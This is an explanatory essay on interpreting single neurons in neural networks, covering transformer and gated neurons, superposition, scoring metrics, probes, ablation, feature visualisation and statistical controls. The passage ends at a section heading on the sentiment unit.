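# Reading single neurons as features: how it works and where it fails

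## What is a neuron, and why expect one to stand for something?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. Because people don't set the weights by hand, they don't know in advance what the parts of a trained network compute. Interpretability research tries to find out, and its simplest method is to study the network's smallest working parts, its neurons, one at a time. Researchers record which inputs make a neuron active, look for what those inputs share, and name the neuron after it. For example, if a neuron in an image classifier becomes active on dog snouts and little else, they label it a dog-snout detector.

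The method assumes that a single neuron stands for a single thing, and researchers disagree about how often that holds. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reported that some neurons in image models match clean features but that such neurons seemed rare in large language models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in current models are readable.

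### The neuron inside a transformer

A neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

activation = f(w · x + b)

The product w · x is large when x points in roughly the same direction as w, so the weights act as a template and the activation measures how well the input matches it. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights (2, −1) and a bias of −1, the input (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which ReLU keeps. The input (1, 2) gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The function f has to be nonlinear because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

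Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. That vector is the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of layer i's attention block, which moves information between tokens, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the same layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

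The neurons are in the middle of the MLP. The MLP multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get a sum for each neuron, applies the nonlinearity to each sum, and multiplies the resulting activations by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) defines a neuron as one unit of the MLP that receives the residual stream at one position of the input and outputs one number. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in all, and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

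Each neuron also has an output vector, its own column of the second matrix. The MLP multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the stream. The output vector does not depend on the input, so the neuron's effect always lies along the same line, and only its size and sign vary. If a neuron responds equally to cats and to cars, it changes the stream in the same way for both, and later layers need the contributions of other neurons to tell the two apart.

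### Gated neurons and their two poles

Many current language models use a more complicated unit, the gated neuron, which takes two readings of the stream and multiplies them. The most common version is SwiGLU, which, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), model families such as PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen have adopted. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron by three weight vectors. Leaving out details of normalisation, it adds to the stream

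Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Swish stays close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, and it dips slightly below zero in between. The activation is the product of the first two factors, so it can take either sign:

| Gate reading | Input reading | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | adds the output vector |
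| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | subtracts the output vector |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | subtracts a little of it |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | adds a little of it |

The two signs are called the neuron's poles. The texts that drive a neuron to one pole may have nothing in common with the texts that drive it to the other, so it makes sense to read each pole separately. Cammarata's estimates of how many neurons are readable count poles rather than whole neurons. Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze point out.

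Activations of the same sign can still mix different cases. The same two researchers later built a viewer that sorts a neuron's activations by all four sign combinations of its two readings. In *GLUScope* (2026) they use it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. This neuron's output vector nearly matches the direction that raises the score of the token "again". When both readings are negative, as in 17% of cases, the strongest activations occur where "again" is a likely next word, for instance after "once", and the neuron makes it more likely. When both readings are positive, the activation is also positive, but the texts show no obvious pattern. This second group has the larger activations, so an ordinary list of the neuron's highest values would have shown only texts with no obvious pattern.

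### Features and directions

"Feature" is the usual word for what a neuron might stand for, but it has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature, so a mixture such as "cat plus car" qualifies as much as cat or car does. A narrower one counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered but chemists had not. They lean towards a third, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it also builds in the hope that neurons and features coincide once a network is large enough. For most purposes, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether or not a single neuron carries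 it.

A feature that no single neuron represents may still lie along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender had a direction that ran across many coordinates. Directions are also easy for the network to use, because a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and so can pick out a feature along a direction in one step. A single neuron is the special case of a direction with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others.

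A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) give the example of a neuron that activates for both cats and cars. They write that if every neuron were monosemantic, understanding a network would be as tractable as characterising its neurons and their connections.

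### One unit per concept, or many

Neuroscientists had the same argument about brains long before. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle. In 1972 Horace Barlow generalised from such findings in a "neuron doctrine" for perception, which held that an animal's perceptions correspond to activity in a small number of highly selective cells. In its extreme form, the doctrine implies a cell that fires only for one's grandmother. Jerome Lettvin had introduced this "grandmother cell" as a joke in a lecture a few years earlier, and the term became a name for the whole position.

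The best-known evidence for selective neurons came in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobes of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One neuron fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. These were not quite grandmother cells, because the Aniston neuron turned out to fire for her co-star Lisa Kudrow as well, and the researchers could show each patient only a small set of pictures, so they could not know what else a cell responded to. Quiroga and colleagues later argued for a sparse code, in which a few cells respond to each concept and each cell responds to a few concepts.

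Other brain areas look much less selective. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings from the frontal lobes of macaques, in which many neurons respond to several task variables at once and their tuning shifts with the context. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, the biological counterpart of polysemanticity.

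The connectionists, who revived neural networks as models of the mind in the 1980s, mostly thought that populations of neurons, rather than single neurons, stand for things. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart made the case for this in 1986. In a local code each unit stands for one thing, while in a distributed code each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can stand for only ten things in a local code, but a distributed code can use any of their 1,024 possible patterns. Similar things can also have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to the others. The drawback is that patterns overlap, so two concepts that are present together can blend and become hard to separate, which does not happen when each has its own unit.

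In the same two-volume collection, Paul Smolensky described the choice as one between coordinate systems. The state of a layer is a point in a space. One set of axes has an axis for each unit, another may have an axis for each concept, and the two sets need not coincide. Both describe the network's behavior equally well if the units are linear, but not if they are nonlinear.

### Two features on two neurons

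A very small case shows what it means for the axes to differ. Take a layer with two neurons and two unrelated features, "the text is in French" with strength f and "the text is a recipe" with strength g. Suppose the first feature lies along the direction (1, 1) and the second along (1, −1). The activations are then

neuron 1 = f + g
neuron 2 = f − g

A French news story (f = 1, g = 0) produces (1, 1), an English recipe produces (1, −1), and a French recipe produces (2, 0). Someone who interprets neuron 1 by its most active inputs will find French recipes at the top, followed by a mixture of other French texts and English recipes, and will call it polysemantic. Neuron 2 responds positively to French and negatively to recipes.

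Both features can still be recovered exactly. There are two features and two neurons, and the features' directions are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Half the sum of the two activations gives f, and half the difference gives g. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would make both neurons monosemantic. Bereska and Gavves list this arrangement first among their explanations of polysemanticity. It differs from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which the researcher Neel Nanda writes that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but not the reverse. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not by itself show that the network has fewer neurons than features.

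### Why a layer might prefer its own axes

If the layer in this example were purely linear, the rotated arrangement would work just as well, because building the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights would give exactly the same outputs. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately breaks this equivalence, because rotating and then applying ReLU gives a different result from applying ReLU and then rotating.

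Passing the two sums above through ReLU can erase the difference between two texts. A French recipe with f = 1 and g = 1 still gives (2, 0). An English text that is very strongly a recipe, with f = 0 and g = 2, gives (2, −2), which ReLU also turns into (2, 0). If each feature had its own neuron, both strengths would pass through unchanged. Training can avoid the loss in other ways, for example with a bias that keeps the second sum above zero, so ReLU favours one feature per neuron but does not require it.

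Elhage and colleagues use the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way. They reserve the word "neuron" for these axes, since it only makes sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable when the basis is privileged. They stress that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* argues that this tendency should be strongest when a layer has more neurons than important features. When important features outnumber neurons, some features have to share neurons.

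There is evidence that the axes of an MLP matter in practice. The 2017 study Network Dissection rotated the axes of image networks to see whether interpretable units would survive. Arora and colleagues made a related comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, looking for the smallest set of units that accounts for the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this difference.

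The residual stream has no nonlinearity of this kind, and in theory its coordinates are arbitrary. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, in an idealised class of networks, one can mix all the stream's coordinates together and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it to get an equivalent network. But *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the stream's axes do carry special significance in trained transformers. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension, and rules out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes.

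Residual-stream coordinates match between language models only slightly better than randomly rotated axes do. De Varda and colleagues took pairs of models, matched each coordinate of one to its most similar coordinate in the other, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. When they rotated the axes at random and repeated the measurement, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. It fell in all 12 pairs, so the original axes are not arbitrary, but a rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than the original axes every time. In a separate comparison of models at different stages of training, the original axes had almost no advantage at the start, but their advantage grew as training went on. De Varda and colleagues suggest that some coordinates get most of their input from a few MLP neurons and so share their tuning, but they have not yet tested this.

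## How do you find out what a neuron responds to?

Researchers usually run the network on a large collection of inputs, record the neuron's activations, and read some of the inputs that activate it. They then form a hypothesis, for example that the neuron responds to French text. To test it, they score the hypothesis on labelled inputs, check which predictions the neuron's output weights promote, and switch the neuron off to see what changes. Each of these steps can make a wrong hypothesis look right.

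### Recording activations and reading examples

In a language model, every neuron has one activation for each token, so a dataset of 300 million tokens gives 300 million activations per neuron. In image networks, "neuron" usually means a channel, which applies the same weights at every position of the image and so produces a map of activations. Researchers often average the map to get one number per image.

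The top-activating examples are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the data, though they are the natural place to start reading. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the neurons of seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One neuron in the smallest model responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and the beginning of "International Covenant". Yet in a search over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words starting with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only the top examples would have labelled it a detector for a fragment of German, and a different dataset could have suggested a different label.

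It therefore helps to sort the activations into bands and read random examples from each. If a label fits the top band but not the ones below, it describes only the neuron's strongest activations. Gurnee and colleagues also computed a neuron's average activation for each token in the vocabulary. Some neurons had seemed to respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport. The averages showed that these neurons respond to nearly any word connected with the sport, except for the "hockey" neuron, which appears to respond to Canada.

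A neuron's lowest activations can matter as much as its highest. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish one language from the others. Earlier methods could find only neurons that are more active on the target language, but some neurons mark a language by taking negative values. When the researchers intervened on English neurons, they found that those with positive values supported English output, while those with negative values helped the model switch from English into another language.

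A few handpicked neurons reveal little about the rest of the network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model that limits how many neurons can be active at once, reports on 20 neurons drawn at random. All 20 respond to a recognisable concept, such as planning verbs ("plan", "brainstorm") or loud sounds. A random sample supports a conclusion about the whole model, but 20 neurons is a small sample. If one neuron in seven were unreadable, a random sample of 20 would still contain only readable ones about 5% of the time.

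### Scoring a hypothesis

A good label predicts how the neuron behaves on inputs that the researcher has not yet read. To test this, the researcher needs inputs with labels for the concept and a threshold above which the neuron counts as firing. Every input then falls into one of four groups. It is a true positive (TP) if the neuron fires and the concept is present, a false positive (FP) if the neuron fires without the concept, a false negative (FN) if the concept is present but the neuron stays silent, and a true negative (TN) if neither occurs. Three common scores follow from the counts:

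precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

intersection over union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that occur when the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron fires. IoU combines the two, because it falls both when the neuron fires without the concept and when it misses an occurrence. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), also combines them and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

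Correlation needs no threshold. If a is the activation on each input and c is 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere, then

correlation = mean[(a − mean a) × (c − mean c)] / (sd a × sd c)

where sd is the standard deviation. The last common score is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the neuron is more active on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it, with ties counting half.

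Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tokens carry a concept, and that a neuron fires on 150 tokens, of which 90 carry it. There are then 90 true positives, 60 false positives, 10 false negatives and 9,840 true negatives. Recall is 90/100 = 90%, precision is 90/150 = 60%, and IoU is 90/160 = 0.56. With activations recorded simply as 1 or 0, the correlation is

(10,000 × 90 − 150 × 100) / √(150 × 9,850 × 100 × 9,900) ≈ 0.73

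The neuron fires on nearly every occurrence of the concept, but two in five of its firings have some other cause. That may be good enough for detecting the concept. The next step in explaining the neuron is to read the 60 tokens the label doesn't cover.

Network Dissection, the first automatic labelling method, used images in which every pixel was labelled with the concepts it showed. It measured the overlap between the pixels where a neuron was active and the pixels of each concept, using intersection over union (IoU). According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), it assigned a concept to a neuron if the IoU exceeded 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach this threshold when they share only about 8% of their area, so a label can be the best match available and still describe the neuron poorly.

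### Scores that favour the wrong label

Most concepts are rare, and for rare concepts, false positives barely lower some scores. The table compares the neuron from the example with a much less selective one, which fires on the same 90 tokens and 1,000 others.

| Score | Fires on 150 tokens | Fires on 1,090 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 60% | 8% |
| IoU | 0.56 | 0.08 |
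| Correlation | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.90 |

AUC barely falls, because 1,000 false positives are only about a tenth of the 9,900 tokens without the concept. Plain accuracy, the share of tokens on which neuron and label agree, has the same weakness, since a neuron that never fired would be 99% accurate.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores for problems of this kind. They illustrate the issue with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron fires only on the pets. The label "animal" has perfect precision, since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, while the labels "dog" and "cat" have perfect recall. Of these scores, only IoU singles out "pet" as the best label. (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction, which swaps the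 names of precision and recall. The names here follow the worked example.)

Their two sanity checks generalise this case. One deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds an equal number of false labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both checks. Correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) passed, meaning they fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Precision did not fall for any neuron when the researchers added false labels. AUC failed one check or the other, depending on whether the neuron or the label was treated as the truth.

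The failure of precision matters because one of the most common ways to evaluate a label is to show people the top-activating inputs and ask whether the label fits. This measures precision alone, so labels that are too general score well. To save labelling effort, researchers often compute a correlation on a sample that is half top-activating inputs and half random ones, which has a milder form of the same problem. In real networks, adding false labels lowered the correlation over all inputs for 99.9% of neurons, but lowered the correlation over the half-and-half sample for only 60%.

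Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, measuring how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU and F1 each scored 0.81, and precision scored 0.67. Correlation over the half-and-half sample scored only 0.66. Scores that used the full range of activations did somewhat better than those that reduced each activation to firing or not firing, probably because thresholding discards information.

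### The one-neuron probe

One can also start from a concept and search for its neuron. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Gurnee and colleagues limit the probe to k neurons. With k = 1 it becomes

probability that the concept is present = 1 / (1 + e^−(βa + β₀))

where a is the neuron's activation and training sets β and β₀. The probe amounts to a threshold on one neuron. To choose the neuron, they first keep those whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the concept, then search among these for the best predictor and measure its F1 score on new inputs. They did this for over 100 properties in all seven Pythia models. The technique remains in use. Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, apply probes of this family to compare ordinary models with mixture-of-experts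 models, which send each token to a few of many MLP blocks.

Precision and recall help refine the result. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the concept, or to several things. For example, one neuron that the probe selected for passive verbs fires on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the concept. Another neuron, selected for verbs in general, fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

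Both numbers depend on which inputs the researcher chooses as negative examples. In a test for "politician", a neuron for people in general will do well if the negative examples are random words, and a neuron for anything political will do well if they are other people. The proportion of negative examples matters too. The neuron in the worked example fires on 60 of the 9,900 tokens without the concept, or 0.6%. In a balanced test with 100 tokens with the concept and 100 without, it would average less than one false positive, and its precision would rise from 60% to about 99%. Gurnee and colleagues found a real example, a neuron for the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. In running text, less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

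A successful probe does not show that its neuron is the only one that would have worked. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a method that uses sparse probes to find neurons that predict when a model will make things up. The predictions held up on other models and datasets. But in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with other candidates. The selection was also only moderately stable when the researchers repeated it on resampled data. Such a list therefore does not establish where the model stores the property.

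### Output weights and ablation

So far, the evidence concerns what makes a neuron fire. The output vector shows what the neuron does when it fires. The matrix that turns the final residual stream into next-token scores, called the unembedding, holds one vector u for each token. The neuron's direct effect on a token's score is approximately

activation × (u · w_out)

where w_out is the neuron's output vector. Sorting the vocabulary by this product shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. The approximation leaves out the final normalisation and anything that later layers do with the neuron's output, so it is most informative near the end of the network.

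Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens, especially "However" and "Finally", and lower the scores of most lowercase ones, as expected before a new sentence. But they also raise the scores of a few lowercase tokens, such as "amazon" and "wordpress". This suggests that they also help the model write web addresses, where a full stop comes before a lowercase name.

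Ablation tests whether the model depends on the neuron. The researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average value, and measures how much worse the model predicts text. If the label is right, predictions should get worse mainly on text that contains the concept. In the smallest of the seven Pythia models, ablating one French-text neuron raised the loss (the standard measure of prediction error) on French text by 8%. In the largest, the increase was 0.2%. The loss on other text barely changed.

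Researchers can also compare a neuron's effect with that of other neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected between 53 and 92 neurons that help to distinguish AI-written from human text in BERT, an older language model. Copying these neurons' activations from a run on AI-written text into a run on human text had 10 to 16 times the effect of copying those of random neurons. The top-ranked neuron alone produced only 2 to 7% of the full group's effect, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about the group than about any single neuron.

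Large activations are not a reliable sign that a neuron is important. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) zeroed neurons in five language models to see which ones the models didn't need. Attribution methods, which estimate each neuron's influence on the output, identified these neurons much better than activation size did.

An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because another neuron may do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives a minimal example in which units A and B both copy the same input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Someone who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither is involved.

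### Feature visualisation

Instead of searching a dataset for inputs that activate a neuron, one can construct such an input. Feature visualisation starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the activation:

x ← x + η × ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation on it, and η is a small step size. Additional constraints keep the image from looking like noise. For a neuron that detects feathers, the result may be a picture full of feather-like texture. The method works better for images than for text, because pixels can change gradually and tokens cannot.

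*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that such pictures can have nothing to do with how a neuron treats ordinary images. The researchers built a small circuit around an existing feather neuron. One unit detects whether the input is a natural image or an artificial visualisation. The circuit passes on the feather neuron's response to natural images and a donut neuron's response to visualisations, so its output unit responds to feathers in photographs but its visualisation shows a donut. The researchers could do this for an entire layer, and could also make a visualisation show the Mona Lisa. Manipulating the whole last layer of an image classifier reduced its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

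Ordinary networks do not contain circuits designed to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified classifier. If the visualisation of the "cat" output shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a visualisation resembled those from photographs of its own class about as little as activations from photographs of unrelated classes resemble each other. The resemblance grew only in the last third.

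Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose you know which inputs activate a neuron most and least, and how strongly, and want to predict its activation on another input. If you guess the midpoint between the two extremes, you can't be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule has a better guarantee, because neurons with the same extremes can behave differently in between. This is a worst-case result, and trained neurons may be more predictable. Lists of top-activating examples have the same limitation, since they also contain only extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always together with examples from a dataset.

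### Properties that occur together

If two properties usually occur together in the data, a neuron that responds to one will also seem to respond to the other. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, give the example of a neuron for golden retrievers. If the negative examples are all animals other than dogs, the label "pembroke", a breed of corgi, may score well too. They therefore use close relatives of the proposed concept as negative examples. A language model lists the relatives, an image generator produces pictures of them, and the score is the probability that the neuron is more active on the concept than on its relatives. This score is an AUC, but its negative examples are much harder to distinguish from the concept than random images are.

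Newly generated inputs also help when the coincidence is specific to one dataset. Bai and colleagues use language models to propose five labels for a neuron from its top-activating images, then generate ten new images for each label and check which set activates the neuron most. A label based on a coincidence, such as a background shared by the original photographs, should do badly on the new images. The weakness of this approach, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, is that images that weren't generated for a concept may still contain it. Counting those images as negatives makes it attractive to use scores that tolerate missing labels, and those scores favour labels that are too specific.

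The most direct control in text is to change as little as possible. One can test a neuron for French by comparing its activation on the same sentence in French and in English, or test a neuron for politicians by changing only the person's profession in a sentence. The activation should change with the concept and not with other changes to the text.

Gurnee and colleagues used contrasts of this kind to find neurons for compound terms such as "social security", comparing the full term with phrases that contained only one of its words. Many neurons separated the two almost perfectly, but in a wider collection of text they also fired on many different unrelated phrases. Minimal changes rule out only the alternatives that a researcher has thought of, so researchers still need to read a broad sample of activations.

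### Chance matches

A search over many neurons and many concepts will find some matches by chance. Suppose a researcher compares 10,000 neurons with 1,000 concepts and accepts every match with p = 0.001 or less, meaning that an unrelated pair would match this well at most once in 1,000 tries. That gives 10 million pairs, so about 10,000 would pass even if none were truly related.

The standard corrections make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.001 / 10,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁰, which keeps the probability of even one false match below 0.001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted to a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most q × k / m, and accepts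 the first k matches.

The BERT study of AI-written text used this procedure with q = 0.05. For each text generator, it tested ten neurons against four surface properties of the text, and 31 to 37 of the 40 associations remained significant. All of these were moderate in size, so the neurons track surface properties to some extent, but no single property accounts for what they detect.

With a lot of data, even a weak match between a neuron and a concept can pass a significance test. If a concept appears on 100 of 10,000 tokens and an unrelated neuron fires on 150, they coincide on 1.5 tokens on average, and an overlap of 7 is enough for p = 0.001. The best of 10 million chance matches would overlap on only about a dozen tokens, with a correlation below 0.1, while the neuron in the worked example overlaps on 90. Requiring a strong match as well as a significant one would therefore remove the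 accidental matches in this idealised case.

In real data, tokens from the same document are not independent. If most of the 100 tokens come from two or three long articles, any neuron that responds to some other peculiarity of those articles will match them well. The remedy is to test the selected pairs again on documents that were not used in the search. If 10,000 chance matches are tested again at p = 0.001 on independent data, only about 10 should pass. The second score is also a less biased estimate of a match's strength, because picking the best of many matches tends to favor those whose first scores were raised by chance.

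### Untrained networks and random directions

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, their standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. In a paper whose title refers to this experiment, Méloux and colleagues did something similar with a version of BERT with random weights. They recorded its activations on 300 film reviews and found several that correlated with whether the review was positive, although the network had never learned anything.

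A correction for multiple comparisons removes these findings, but not every such illusion. The researchers also trained probes to recognise positive reviews from each layer of the trained BERT, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But when they repeated the procedure on 100 copies with random weights, none of the trained layers was statistically distinguishable from the random ones. Each word still produces its own pattern of activations in a random layer, so a probe can learn which patterns go with praise. For the same reason, a neuron with random weights will be more active on some words than on others, and its top-activating examples may well have something in common.

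The control is to run the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. With B such networks,

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Twenty untrained networks are enough to reach p = 0.048. A variant of the control keeps the trained token vectors and randomises only the later layers, to show what those layers add. Méloux and colleagues did this for a probe that predicts a place's location from its name in a small Pythia model. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and after passing through random layers they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so towards the end of the network. But if they had been compared only with guessing, they would have seemed to add information that was already in the token vectors.

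These experiments used probes on whole layers, so they do not show how often labels for single neurons would fail the same test. A further control for single neurons keeps the trained network but replaces each neuron with a random direction in its layer. De Varda and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by rotating the axes of the residual stream. A high score in a trained network but not in a random one shows that the layer has learned something about the concept. Only a higher score for neurons than for random directions is evidence that neurons are a better place to look for the concept than an arbitrary set of axes. The best of 10,000 neurons should be compared with the best of 10,000 random directions, because the best of so many will look good in either case.

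## What has reading single neurons found, and do those neurons matter?

Researchers have found neurons that respond to faces, to the sentiment of a review, to Spider-Man and to sums. Most of these findings began as correlations, meaning the neuron was active when the concept was present. A correlation does not show that the network relies on the neuron. For example, a neuron could fire on every French sentence and on nothing else, but if its output vector were all zeros, removing it would not change the network's output.

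Researchers can show that a neuron helps cause a behaviour only by changing its activation and watching the output. In *Mechanistic?*, a short history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that many early studies of neurons in language models checked their findings this way, although few started from a causal question.

### Faces, cats and lamps

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) reported what became known as the "cat neuron". The researchers trained a nine-layer network only to reconstruct unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then tested every neuron as a detector. For faces, they used 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed a face. They tried 20 thresholds for each neuron and kept the best result. The table compares the best neurons with simpler detectors.

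| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

The cat neuron misclassified about a quarter of the images, and always answering "no" would misclassify about 35%, so it was a weaker detector than its fame suggests. Le and colleagues chose the best neuron and threshold on the same images they used for scoring, which makes the result look better. But they chose the best untrained neuron in the same way, and it barely beat guessing, so selection explains little of the improvement. When they removed training images in which a standard face detector had found a face, the best face neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces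 from the videos. They did not ablate any neurons, so the experiment doesn't show what the network used them for.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared every unit with 1,197 concepts, rather than searching for a few chosen ones. They counted a unit as active only where its activation was in its top 0.5%. To check the automatic labels, they showed people the image regions that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units were interpretable, meaning that people agreed with an earlier human description of the unit. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the dataset had few concepts for simple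 colours and textures.

The same study tested whether single units match human concepts better than random combinations of units do. An earlier paper had found no difference in interpretability between the two. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of different concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. So the match between units and human concepts depended on the axes that training had produced. Since the next layer can undo a rotation, the network could have classified images equally well without that match.

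The training task also affected what the units detected. A network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, reduced the number of concept detectors even though it slightly improved accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training.

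### The sentiment unit

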